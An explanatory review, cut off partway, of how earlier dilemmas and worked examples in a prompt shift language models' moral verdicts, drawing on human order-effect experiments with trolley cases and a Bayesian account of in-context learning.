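# How Earlier Cases and Worked Examples in a Prompt Shift a Language Model's Moral Judgments

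## What counts as a prior case, an example and an order effect

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers test these models on moral dilemmas, situations in which every option has a moral drawback. They ask whether an action is permissible and record the model's judgment, or verdict (such as "permissible", "no" or "save group A"). They often present each dilemma on its own. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) tested several models this way with dilemmas about honesty. The paper lists as a limitation that it did not examine what happens when dilemmas appear as worked examples or within a longer sequence.

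Companies that use a model to moderate comments or mark exams often run many items through one conversation because that is cheaper than opening a new one for each item, as Temkit (2026) notes in *AMEL*. The model's verdict on a case in such a series can differ from its verdict on the same case alone. This section defines the earlier material and what it means for two verdicts to differ.

### How an earlier case reaches the model

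A prompt is the text a model receives. Software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses all the tokens together to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and the process repeats.

Chat works the same way. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers who use open models, explains that software converts the list of messages into a single sequence, usually with special markers for who is speaking, and the model continues that sequence. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, do not change during the conversation. So an earlier dilemma can affect the model's answer to the present one only if its text, or whatever the software has kept of it, is still in the input.

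The developer controls that input. Programs that call Anthropic's Claude models normally resend the whole conversation with every request, and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* states that the earlier replies need not have come from Claude. An experimenter can therefore create a scripted history by writing an answer, putting it under the model's label, and asking the next question as if the model had given that answer. A scripted answer and a real one are the same input if their words and markers are identical.

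### Switch and Push

Two versions of the trolley problem serve as the running example. In Switch, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into the trolley's path, which stops the trolley and kills him. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, trace Switch to the philosopher Philippa Foot and Push to Judith Jarvis Thomson. In both cases one person dies and five live, yet people tend to accept diverting the trolley and reject pushing the man. This difference makes it easier to see when a verdict on one case carries over to the other.

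### What an earlier case contributes

A prior case is any dilemma that appears earlier in the same prompt or conversation, with or without a verdict. It can supply a story, a verdict, a reason for the verdict, and an apparent author of the verdict. Experiments often change several of these at once, which makes their results hard to interpret.

Here is a made-up prompt in three versions. Each ends with the same request: "A runaway trolley is heading for five workers. A bystander could divert it onto a side track, where it would kill one worker. Is it permissible to divert it? Answer yes or no."

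| Version | What stands before the Switch question |
|---|---|
| Story only | "A runaway trolley is heading for five workers. A man could stop it by pushing a stranger off a footbridge into its path. The stranger would die and the five would live." |
| Story with a supplied verdict | The same story, followed by "Is it permissible to push? Answer: No." All of it stands in the user's message, as a worked example. |
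| Story with the model's own answer | The same story and question, sent as a separate first request. The model answers "No", and that answer stays in the conversation under the model's label. |

The second version adds a question and a verdict to the first. This makes the prior case an exemplar, which is a prior case supplied with its verdict. A prompt with a few exemplars is called "few-shot". The third version keeps the story and verdict from the second but changes who seems to have given the verdict.

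None of the three includes a reason. Reasons need separate treatment because two reasons for the same verdict can have different implications for another case. If the answer to Push reads "No, because one may never kill an innocent person," the reason also forbids diverting the trolley in Switch. If it reads "No, because pushing uses the stranger's body as a tool," the reason does not rule out diverting the trolley, since nobody uses the worker on the side track as a tool. An experimenter who gives only "No" cannot tell which of these reasons, if either, the model would have supplied.

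A practical drawback of the third version is that the experimenter no longer chooses the verdict. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked four OpenAI models about both trolley cases a hundred times each per wording, and GPT-4o never endorsed pushing. An experimenter who wants to know how GPT-4o judges Switch after approving of Push would have to script the approval.

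Experimenters can also choose which of a model's real answers stay in the prompt. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) compares three conditions for collecting a model's ratings of the feelings attached to outcomes. In one, each outcome gets its own independent prompt. In another, the model rates outcomes in sequence, and its earlier ratings accumulate in the prompt. The second of the paper's two studies also included gambling choices, which the researchers left out of the running history so that the model could not settle into repeating them.

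### Order between cases and order within a case

"Order effect" has two meanings in this literature, which Wiegmann and colleagues distinguish. A within-scenario effect comes from the order of the information inside one case, such as whether the good or the bad consequences come first. A between-scenarios effect comes from having judged a different case beforehand. From here on, "order effect" alone means a between-scenarios effect, a difference in the judgment of a case that depends on whether another case came before it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman report in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* that people show such effects too, and that their judgments of Switch move more than their judgments of Push.

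Models are very sensitive to order within a case. When Himmelreich changed "Yes or No" to "No or Yes" at the end of the Switch question, GPT-4o-mini's rate of "yes" fell from 100% to 88%. Yuan and colleagues found that their models leaned towards whichever option came last, so a model was more likely to recommend lying if the lie was the second option. The order of facts matters as well. In an experiment in *On Psychology of AI* (2025), models rated job-style candidates one at a time on a five-point scale, with each description listing either the good or the bad traits first. Google's Gemini gave the higher rating to the candidate with the bad traits first in 59% of pairs, and to the other candidate in 1.5%. (The rest were ties.)

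In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) showed five models pairs of short scenes, each scene violating a different moral principle, and asked which violation was worse. They did this at six levels of severity, which gave 30 sets of comparisons, and ran each set with the scenes in both orders. In 26 of the 30 sets, swapping the scenes changed the ranking of the principles or the way the choices failed to form a ranking. This is an option-order effect, like one caused by changing "Yes or No" to "No or Yes", rather than a between-case effect, because the two scenes are options in a single question and the model gives no verdict on the first before it reads the second.

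A test of whether Push affects Switch therefore has to keep the order of facts and options inside Switch fixed, or randomize it, across all conditions. A 12-point shift from swapping two words is large enough to be mistaken for the effect of an earlier dilemma.

### "Switch after Push" is a different prompt

The simplest test compares a model's judgment of Switch alone with its judgment of Switch after Push. The second prompt is longer, describes a second trolley and a second death, and may include a verdict and an answer format. Any of these differences could change the judgment, and only some have to do with Push coming first.

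A separate literature, on in-context learning, studies order in a stricter sense. In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour in response to patterns in its prompt, with no change to its weights, and few-shot prompts are the standard way to produce it. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the effect of reordering examples with the effect of choosing different ones. For each task, they built ten sets of examples and put each set into ten different orders. They then measured how much accuracy varied across the orders of one set, and across sets when the order followed a fixed rule. The average standard deviations were close, at about 2.0 percentage points for reordering and 2.3 for changing the set. The tasks were topic classification, general knowledge and mathematics, so these sizes may not carry over to moral dilemmas, but the distinction between the order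 and the choice of examples still applies.

Going from "Switch alone" to "Switch after Push" changes the set of earlier cases from none to one. Testing whether the order of earlier cases matters requires at least two, such as Push and a lifeboat dilemma, presented before Switch in both orders. A result from one kind of test is weak evidence about the other, because a model's judgment of Switch might change when Push is added but not when the earlier cases are reordered.

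A better control for the simple test is Switch presented after an unrelated item of similar length and format, because having any history can itself shift answers. In Temkit's experiments with non-moral yes/no questions, even a history split evenly between "yes" and "no" moved answers by about ten percentage points on average compared with no history.

A model may see later cases before it judges the first one. If it answers Switch before Push enters the conversation, it judges Switch alone. If one message contains both stories and asks for both verdicts, the model has Push in its input when it answers Switch, whichever story comes first. Studies that present all their cases in one message therefore have no case that the model judges in isolation.

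### Measuring the shift

The baseline is the model's judgment of the same case with no prior cases in the prompt. In Himmelreich's data, when the prompt described the situation in full, the four models endorsed diverting the trolley 94% to 100% of the time. Their baselines for Push ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to 71% for o3-mini, a reasoning model.

A baseline is valid only for the wording it was measured with, and apparently only around the time it was measured. GPT-4o endorsed diverting the trolley 100% of the time when the prompt described the case, but only 14% of the time when the prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem", mostly because it refused or gave no clear answer. Nine days earlier, the same version of the model had endorsed diverting it 30% of the time with that second wording. Using a baseline from another paper, or from a month earlier, could therefore make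 an order effect appear where none exists.

Percentages are awkward for measuring shifts near 0 or 100, so researchers often use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of an answer divided by the probability of its alternative:

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An even split has log-odds of zero. The 71% for o3-mini on Push has log-odds of $\ln(0.71/0.29)$, or about 0.90, if everything other than "yes" counts as the alternative. A rise from 50% to 55% adds 0.20, whereas a rise from 94% to 99% adds 1.84, because the second cuts the alternative from 6% to 1%. The effect of a prior case is the log-odds of "yes" with the case present minus the log-odds at baseline.

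The formula gives infinity at exactly 100%, which is a problem when a model answers "yes" in all of a hundred trials. Instead of counting answers, Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible first tokens of its reply. They point out that this captures the model before it has written any reasoning, and that models sometimes reach a different conclusion after reasoning. Yuan and colleagues read the probabilities twice, once immediately and once after the model has deliberated.

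Assimilation occurs when a later judgment moves towards the earlier verdicts. Temkit gave twelve models questions about code, online comments and meals, either on their own or after a series of earlier questions, 90% of which had been answered "yes". The mostly-"yes" history raised the rate of "yes" answers by 5.3 percentage points on average.

Contrast is movement away from the earlier verdicts. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) had models accept or reject 30 research proposals in shuffled batches. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of the proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came right after an acceptance, a gap of 6.4 points, or about 0.30 in log-odds. Each batch held each proposal once, so the proposals left after an acceptance were slightly weaker on average, and even a judge whose verdict on each proposal never changed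 would show a gap of about 3.4 points. But Li and Ding also fitted a statistical model that accounts for each proposal's quality, and found that an acceptance still lowered the chance of another acceptance for all three judges they tested.

If a model has just rejected pushing in Push, assimilation would make it less willing to divert the trolley in Switch, while contrast would make it more willing, because diverting would seem mild by comparison. Models like Himmelreich's have plenty of room to show assimilation but almost none to show contrast, because their baseline willingness to divert is already 94% to 100%.

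If approval of Switch falls after a rejected Push, three explanations would fit. The first is in-context learning, in which the model treats the earlier case as an example of how to answer dilemmas in this prompt and continues the pattern. The second is priming, in which the earlier case makes related ideas or responses more available when the model processes the next case, without the model inferring what the task requires. The third is consistency-seeking, in which the model adjusts its later verdict to agree with the judgments or principles it has already stated.

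## What earlier cases do to human moral judgments

Most ideas about why judging one dilemma should affect the next come from experiments on people. Results from language models can also be compared with these experiments. If a model approves of Switch less after judging Push, but approves of Push just as much after judging Switch, it resembles people in that respect.

### Philosophers and the doctrine of double effect

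The standard philosophical explanation of the difference between Switch and Push is the doctrine of double effect. It holds that harming someone as a means to a good outcome is worse than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect. Under this doctrine, the man on the footbridge in Push dies as a means, while the worker on the side track in Switch dies as a side effect.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of cases to professional philosophers and to two groups of non-philosophers, and varied which case came first. Some pairs resembled Push and Switch. Others set active harm against passive harm (snatching a life preserver from a drowning person, or failing to offer one's own), or compared the same drunk driving with and without a fatal accident. Later in the questionnaire, participants said whether they accepted general principles behind these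 distinctions. These are the philosophers' answers for the trolley pair:

| Order | Rated the two cases the same | Endorsed the doctrine of double effect |
|---|---|---|
| Push first | 73% | 46% |
| Switch first | 54% | 62% |

Philosophers who saw Push first mostly rated both cases the same, and fewer of them then accepted a principle that separates the two. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suspect that people try to stay consistent by adopting whatever principle fits the verdicts they have just given. The order of the cases affected philosophers' ratings about as much as everyone else's.

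In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to remove the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated Switch and one other case, either Push or a variant called Drop, in which a lever drops the victim into the trolley's path. The researchers told half the participants to reflect, to think about how they would answer different versions of the case, and to wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

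The instructions roughly doubled the time people took, but the order effect remained. Across all participants, 45% rated Push and Switch the same when Push came first, against 24% when Switch came first. Philosophers who knew the trolley problem beforehand, called themselves experts on it, or said they already had a stable opinion shifted with the order as much as the others did. Among professors specializing in ethics, 56% rated both cases the same when Push or Drop came first, against 26% when Switch came first.

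The shift in endorsement of the doctrine did not replicate. This time 62% of philosophers endorsed it after seeing Push or Drop first and 59% after seeing Switch first, a difference well within chance. Non-philosophers shifted in the opposite direction to the one expected, from 51% with Switch first to 58% with Switch second. The 2012 result may still be real, because the questionnaire had changed in several ways and too few participants matched the original conditions for a proper comparison. But it is much less secure than the order effect on judgments about the cases.

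One effect on principles did appear in 2015, but it came from which case people saw, not the order. When asked about harming one person to help several, 32% of philosophers who had seen Drop said that doing the harm face to face was morally better than doing it less personally, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push.

### Switch moves more than Push

Schwitzgebel and Cushman used a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Diverting the trolley in Switch was rated 3.2 on average when Switch came first and 4.2 when it came second. Pushing in Push was rated 5.5 when Push came first and 5.2 when second. Ratings of Push were therefore slightly less harsh after Switch, but order changed the ratings of Switch about three times as much.

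In smaller experiments, the order of the cases usually doesn't affect judgments of Push. In one by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello (2008), which Wiegmann and colleagues review, 94% of participants accepted diverting the trolley when they judged it first and 78% when they judged it after Push. Acceptance of pushing was 46% in one order and 48% in the other.

Wiegmann and colleagues then asked whether an earlier case could turn approval of Switch into disapproval. They expected a verdict to carry over more easily between cases that differ only slightly, so they put three intermediate cases between Push and Switch. In Trap, a button opens a trapdoor under the victim. In Redirect, someone steers a train with a person inside it into the runaway train's path. In Run Over, an empty train blocks the runaway train but kills a person on the connecting track. Each action saves three people and kills one.

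Fifty participants rated all five cases, half starting from Push and half from Switch. In a separate group, 100 students each rated only one case, which gave a baseline. The scale ran from 1 (the agent should not act at all) to 6 (the agent absolutely should).

| Case | Alone | Sequence starting with Switch | Sequence starting with Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Trap | 3.40 | 3.24 | 2.12 |
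| Redirect | 4.15 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Run Over | 4.40 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Switch | 4.45 | 4.08 | 2.68 |

People who started with Switch gave ratings near the baseline all the way to Push. People who started with Push were still more disapproving when they reached Switch, where 68% disagreed with diverting the train, compared with 32% of those who judged Switch first. Only three of the 20 people who began by rejecting the push changed to approval at any point in the sequence, while eleven of the 17 who began by approving of the diversion had changed to disapproval by the time they reached Push.

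Wiegmann and colleagues attribute the unusually large effect to the small steps. That is plausible, but the experiment had no group that went straight from Push to Switch, so the evidence comes from a comparison with other researchers' studies.

### Which features of Push carry over

There are two possible explanations for why a "no" influences later judgments more than a "yes". Push may arouse a strong negative emotion that lingers and affects the next judgment. People may also need a reason to forbid an act but not to permit one. For example, someone who forbids the push may think "one must not kill an innocent person", which also rules out diverting the trolley, while someone who permits the diversion may never think of a principle.

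In *Order Effects in Moral Judgment*, Wiegmann and Okan (2012) ran five experiments to find which feature of an earlier case changes the judgment of a later one. To test whether emotion was responsible, they had people read and judge either a story about incest between siblings or a news report about a couple who neglected their baby while raising a virtual child in a game. Neither story changed the rating of Switch. In the same experiment, judging Push first lowered that rating from 4.02 to 3.28 on the six-point scale. This rules out general unpleasantness as the cause, though a feeling tied specifically to killing one person to save others could still carry over.

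Two of the experiments tested whether Switch could be made to affect later judgments as Push does. In one, participants had to justify their verdict on Switch before going on to the other cases. In the other, they first judged a case in which an agent can save either three people or one, which should bring to mind the principle of saving the greater number. Neither change affected the later ratings. Wiegmann and Okan point out that principles could still influence the judgments if "do not kill" carries over to later cases and "save the greater number" is too weak to do so.

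The fourth experiment varied how many people the push would save. Participants rated Switch lower after a case in which the push saved three people, and also, though by less, after one in which it saved a hundred. A case in which the push saved nobody had no detectable effect. Killing a man for nothing is surely at least as wrong as killing him to save three, so strong disapproval of the earlier case cannot be enough to lower the rating of Switch, and the earlier case also has to involve trading lives.

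In the last experiment, the earlier case described a doctor who could kill a healthy person and transplant the organs into three patients. This case also lowered ratings of Switch, but less than Push did. Ratings fell just as much among participants who only read the case and gave no verdict on it. This counts against the view that people are trying to agree with their own previous answers, although these participants almost certainly still formed an opinion of the doctor.

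### Causal model theory

Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014), in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, offer a theory of what must match between two cases. It starts from the order of causes and effects in each:

- **Push:** pushing → the man dies → the others survive.
- **Switch:** diverting → the others survive, and separately, diverting → the worker dies.

In Switch, the action leads to the rescue and to the death by separate paths, and a person can attend to either path alone. A person judging Push doesn't have this choice, because the only path to the rescue runs through the death. Wiegmann and Waldmann therefore call Switch ambiguous and Push unambiguous. They compare Switch to a drawing of a fork that most people see as having four prongs, unless they have just looked at a similar but clear drawing of a fork with three.

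When people judge Switch alone, they focus on the rescue, and when they judge Push, they focus on the killing. If Push comes first, they map its path from action to death onto the matching path in Switch, which makes Switch look more like a killing. If Switch comes first, they can't map its path from action to rescue onto Push, where the rescue depends on the death, so their judgment of Push doesn't shift. The theory predicts this asymmetry only if people evaluate the two cases differently to begin with.

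The theory makes predictions that an explanation based on lingering emotion does not. Wiegmann and Waldmann wrote a reversed case, PosPush, in which an agent saves three people by pushing them off the track, but the train then runs on and kills someone further down. The only path to the death runs through the rescue, so the theory predicts that seeing PosPush first will raise approval of Switch. Approval rose from 4.28 to 4.69, a small increase that was significant only on a one-tailed test. The theory also predicts that Push and PosPush will not affect each other, despite their very different ratings, because neither contains the path that the other highlights. Push averaged 2.08 when it came first and 2.20 after PosPush, while PosPush averaged 4.27 when it came first and 4.34 after Push.

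The same pattern appeared in three stories without trolleys, about a shark, a fire and a gas leak, each with a Push-like and a Switch-like version. In the shark story, a shark threatens three swimmers. A bystander can shoot someone so that he falls in and the shark eats him (Push-like), or make a noise that sends the shark towards another swimmer (Switch-like). Ratings of the Switch-like versions fell from 3.87 to 3.33 after a Push-like version, even one from a different story. Ratings of the Push-like versions barely changed, at 2.60 and 2.69.

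A simpler explanation for the asymmetry is that people are sure of their answer to Push, which they rate near the bottom of the scale, but unsure about Switch, which they rate nearer the middle. To test this, Wiegmann and Waldmann raised the number of people saved to 1,000, which raised the rating for Push to 3.08, near the midpoint, and for Switch to 4.94. If confidence were the cause, the rating for Push should now have been the one that shifted. Instead, Switch fell to 3.66 after Push, and Push barely changed. This matters for models as well, because an equal change in log-odds moves a probability near 50% much further than one near zero, and that alone could produce an asymmetry.

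In their final experiment, people rated each action on a scale from 1 (a clear case of killing) to 6 (a clear case of saving). Switch scored 3.95 when it came first and 3.13 after Push, while Push scored about 2.5 in either order. So seeing Push first changed how people described the action in Switch, as the theory requires. It is less clear whether the new description caused the lower approval or merely accompanied it.

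### Teacups in place of people

If causal structure is what matters, it should still matter when the victims are objects. *Sacrificing objects instead of persons* (Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann, 2023) tested this with teacups. In its version of Switch, a toy train is about to break five cups and someone can divert it towards one. In its version of Push, a toy truck is about to break the cups and someone can stop it by throwing a cup at it. The causal paths are the same as in the trolley cases, but hardly anyone gets upset about broken cups.

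They first asked 333 people whether the action broke a household rule against breaking teacups. People thought throwing a cup broke the rule more clearly than diverting the train did, and the order of the cases made no difference. They then asked another 311 people whether the agent should act, and this time the order mattered. People found diverting the train less acceptable when they had considered the throwing case first, and throwing the cup more acceptable when they had considered the train case first.

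The second result is evidence against emotion being necessary for an order effect, since one appeared with almost nothing to be emotional about. It is also a problem for causal model theory, which predicts that judgments of the throw should not have changed. Mihailov and colleagues think their results favour the theory overall, but they concede that it needs to take account of what is being sacrificed, and that they cannot yet explain the symmetrical effect. Perhaps people's rejection of Push is hard to change because the victim is a person, regardless of the causal path.

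### Learning from the earlier case

A judgment that changes after an earlier case isn't necessarily a mistake, because the earlier case may have taught the person something. Horne and Livengood, in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, distinguish updating effects, which show up in answers people give as they go through the cases, from ordering effects, which show up only in answers people give after seeing all the material. Nearly every experiment above collected a rating after each case, so a lower rating for Switch after Push could mean that people had learned from Push.

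Most people say they strongly agree that one should always do whatever is necessary to save the most lives. Most people also refuse to kill a healthy patient for organs that would save five others, which conflicts with that principle. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) had 195 people judge six short stories and then rate their agreement with several statements, including the principle. For one group, the last story was the organ case.

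That group agreed with the principle less than the control group did. Among the 67 people who came back about six hours later, the gap was 0.79 standard deviations right after the stories and 0.59 when they returned. The slider showed no numbers, so people could not easily repeat their earlier rating. Horne and colleagues argue that a passing mood or a wish to look consistent would have faded by then. The delay is good evidence against a mood but weaker evidence against a wish for consistency, because people can remember a story about stolen organs, and what they thought of it, for six hours.

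Belief updating could also explain the asymmetry. People already agree that saving more lives is better, so approving of the diversion in Switch teaches them nothing new. Rejecting the push contradicts that principle, so they believe it less and have less reason to approve of Switch. Horne and colleagues measured only agreement with the principle, so the link between weaker agreement and lower ratings of Switch is a conjecture. The explanation also fits poorly with the results for philosophers. Of those in the 2015 study, 77% already knew the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect and had little to learn from seeing them again, yet they showed order effects as large as anyone's.

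### Legal cases and movement in the other direction

Order effects matter in practice for courts, which are supposed to treat like cases alike. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) reports five studies in which 1,023 participants, almost all laypeople, decided pairs of life-or-death cases from civil or criminal law.

In the first study, a hospital patient wished to die and donate his organs, and a court had to rule on whether this could lawfully happen on hospital premises. The patient had either multiple sclerosis or long-term depression. When participants judged the multiple sclerosis case first, 62% granted the application, compared with 39% when they judged it just after the depression case, which most people refused. Order did not significantly change the mean acceptability of the depression case. This is the same pattern as with Push and Switch.

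The second study found an effect in the opposite direction. It adapted a Victorian murder trial in which starving sailors had killed and eaten a cabin boy. In one version, the captain and the mate secretly decide to kill the apprentice. In the other, all three draw lots, the captain loses, and he lets the others kill him. People rated how reasonable it was for the survivors to plead that circumstances had forced them. For the killing of the apprentice, the rating was 51.5 out of 100 when that case came first and 36.2 when it followed the drawing of lots. The order did not significantly change the rating for the killing of the captain. The apprentice's killing seems to have looked worse by contrast with one that involved a fair procedure and consent.

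Causal model theory predicts that an earlier case can only move judgments towards the earlier one, so it does not account for the lifeboat result. Neither does a simple desire for consistency, and 88% of the participants in that study said that courts should decide each case on its own merits. The legal researchers considered a broader idea, that one case draws attention to facts people would otherwise overlook in the next. This idea is consistent with shifts in both directions, but the effect did not appear when the researchers tried to make those facts more prominent by other means.

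### What an explanation has to cover

Most of the experiments find assimilation, but an explanation of how earlier cases affect moral judgments must also account for the lifeboat cases, which assimilation alone cannot explain. Judgments of the two teacup cases shift equally, whereas in the trolley cases judgments of Switch shift and judgments of Push hardly change. A firm "no" to the push that saves nobody does not spread to the next case, because carryover depends on a deeper similarity between the cases than both being wrong. An explanation must also cover the principles people endorse afterwards, although the evidence for this effect is the most uneven. A single case lowered agreement with saving the most lives for hours, while the shift in endorsement of the doctrine of double effect appeared in 2012 but was gone in 2015.

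## The in-context learning explanation: earlier cases as evidence about how to answer

Developers train a language model to predict how documents continue, and most documents are fairly consistent from beginning to end. If a web page contains one columnist's answers to ten moral dilemmas, the first nine are a good guide to the tenth, and a model that ignored them would predict the tenth badly. According to the in-context learning explanation, when a prompt contains a verdict on Push followed by a question about Switch, the model likewise uses the verdict as evidence about what kind of answer comes next, and its answer shifts accordingly.

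This explanation relies only on an ability that models certainly have, since few-shot prompts work on many tasks unrelated to morality. It doesn't assume that the model has lingering emotions or wants to look consistent.

### Inferring a hidden concept

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that a model must infer a hidden concept behind a document to continue it coherently. When the prompt is a list of worked examples, the model infers the concept that the examples share. Xie and colleagues built a small artificial dataset in which a hidden concept connected the text of each document, and two types of neural network trained on it learned from examples in the prompt.

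*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) gives the idea as a formula. With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer and $c$ for a concept, it is:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{c} p(y\mid c)\,p(c\mid x)$$

Here $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability of the concept given the prompt, and $p(y\mid c)$ is the probability of the answer under that concept. The model's answer is an average over concepts, weighted by how well each one fits the prompt. For moral dilemmas, a concept could be a moral theory, a type of person, or a simple pattern such as "the answers in this list are always no".

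Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there are only two concepts. The first is an author who counts lives, approves of diverting the trolley in Switch 90% of the time, and rejects the push in Push 30% of the time. The second is an author who forbids killing, approves of the diversion 10% of the time, and rejects the push 90% of the time. With no verdicts in the prompt, the first author has a probability of 75%, so the probability of approval in Switch is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%.

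Suppose the prompt also includes a "no" to Push. The author who forbids killing is three times as likely to give that answer, which cancels the other author's three-to-one lead. Both concepts then have a probability of 50%, and approval of Switch falls to 50%.

The same arithmetic would explain why, in Wiegmann and Okan's experiments on people, a case in which a push saves nobody had no detectable effect on judgments of Switch. A verdict is evidence only to the extent that its probability differs between the concepts. Both imagined authors would reject such a push, so a "no" doesn't help to tell them apart.

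Examples can also influence a model more than an explicit description does. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, told models how often a biased coin lands on heads. Models without instruction training gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80% whatever the prompt stated. As few as three example flips brought the predictions much closer to the true bias, although a hundred didn't eliminate the error.

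### A formula for the number of examples

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned this account into a formula for how far a given number of examples will move an answer. They reduce the concepts to two, a target concept $c$ and everything else, $c'$. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the target after reading the prompt are the odds beforehand multiplied by how much better the target explains the prompt:

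$$\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)}=\frac{p(c)}{p(c')}\times\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}$$

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds after the prompt are then a starting value plus the evidence from the examples.

If every example that fits the target added the same amount, the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples, $N$. Earlier studies had found that later examples add less, in a pattern called a power law. Bigelow and colleagues therefore multiply $N$ by a discount proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$, which gives:

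$$\text{log-odds}=b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

- $N$ is the number of examples, all of which fit the target concept.
- $b$ is the baseline, the log-odds with no examples.
- $\gamma$ (gamma) is the amount that the first example adds.
- $\alpha$ (alpha) sets how quickly the returns diminish. At zero every example counts equally, and near one the later examples add almost nothing.

Bigelow and colleagues assume that the answer that fits the target is as probable as the target itself, so the formula also gives the log-odds of that answer.

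The crossover is the number of examples, $N^*$, at which the answer reaches 50%. Log-odds are zero there, so $\gamma (N^*)^{1-\alpha}=-b$. Dividing by $\gamma$ and removing the exponent gives:

$$N^*=\left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

This applies when the baseline is below 50%, which makes $b$ negative.

### Illustration 1: the same examples with two baselines

Let $\gamma$ be 0.6 and $\alpha$ be 0.5. These are made-up values, not ones fitted to a model. Four examples then add 0.6 × √4, or 1.2, to the log-odds. Here is what happens to an answer with a baseline of 30% and to one with a baseline of 2%:

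| Examples | Baseline of 30% | Baseline of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 2% |
| 1 | 44% | 4% |
| 4 | 59% | 6% |
| 16 | 83% | 18% |
| 64 | 98% | 71% |

With the same evidence in both columns, the first answer crosses 50% after about two examples and the second after about 42. An experimenter who stopped at four examples might conclude that more examples would not change the second answer.

Each further example adds less to the log-odds, from 0.60 for the first to 0.16 for the fourth, so experiments with one earlier case can detect a large share of the effect of a short list.

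### Testing the formula on personas

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. The target concepts were five personas, meaning characters or viewpoints for the model to adopt. One subscribes to moral nihilism, another believes that life has no meaning, and the other three have the traits of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, respectively.

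Each persona came with 1,000 questions asking whether a statement is something the model would say. "Yes" fits the persona for half of the statements and "no" for the other half, so a model that repeated the most common earlier answer would do no better than chance. To match the persona, a model has to answer based on what the statements mean.

The researchers put up to 128 example questions in the prompt, each with the answer the persona would give, and measured the model's probabilities of answering "yes" and "no" to a new question. They averaged the results over 100 random sequences for each number of examples. They also varied activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity to push it towards or away from the persona. Steering adds a term to the formula, and that term is zero without steering.

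The predicted and actual probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 on held-out data, averaged over the five personas. For two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the correlations were 0.98 and 0.97. The formula also predicted where the crossover would fall, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, took on the personas after only a few examples, and the formula fitted its probabilities equally well.

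The researchers held out some steering strengths from the fit. The fit included every number of examples, so the 0.98 doesn't show that results from short prompts can predict results from long ones. The formula also describes averages, and a single prompt may behave quite differently.

These results apply only indirectly to moral dilemmas, because agreeing with a nihilistic statement is different from judging a case. The examples also all fit one persona, whereas a series of verdicts on real dilemmas may not. They were formatted as earlier chat turns, with scripted answers labelled as the model's own, so a model's tendency to match its own past answers might well produce the same curves.

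### Illustration 2: the asymmetry between Switch and Push

The log-odds scale can make Switch move more than Push even when the evidence is equal in both directions. Suppose that a "no" to Push lowers the log-odds of approving of Switch by 1, and that a "yes" to Switch raises the log-odds of approving of Push by 1. The baselines are again made up:

| Case | Approval alone | Approval after the other case | Change |
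|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 70% (log-odds 0.85) | 46% (log-odds −0.15) | −24 points |
| Push | 10% (log-odds −2.20) | 23% (log-odds −1.20) | +13 points |

Switch moves nearly twice as far as Push because it starts closer to the middle. This explanation reproduces the human asymmetry without any theory of how people represent causes. But it probably isn't the full explanation for people, because Push still hardly moved when Wiegmann and Waldmann brought its ratings near the midpoint of the scale.

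For models, the same arithmetic can reverse the pattern, because their approval of Switch may start close to 100%, as it did in Himmelreich's tests. A shift of 1 lowers a baseline of 97% to 92%, a smaller change than the 13 points for Push in the table. So a model that is nearly certain about Switch and slightly less certain about Push should shift more on Push.

### What early few-shot research found

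Early research on few-shot prompts raised doubts about whether models learn from the answers in examples at all. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reported that replacing correct labels with random ones reduced accuracy only slightly. GPT-J's accuracy, under one way of using the examples, fell by 5.0 percentage points, or by 3.5 if the random labels matched the proportions of the correct ones. If moral dilemmas worked like this, changing the earlier verdict on Push from "no" to "yes" would have little effect on the model's verdict on Switch.

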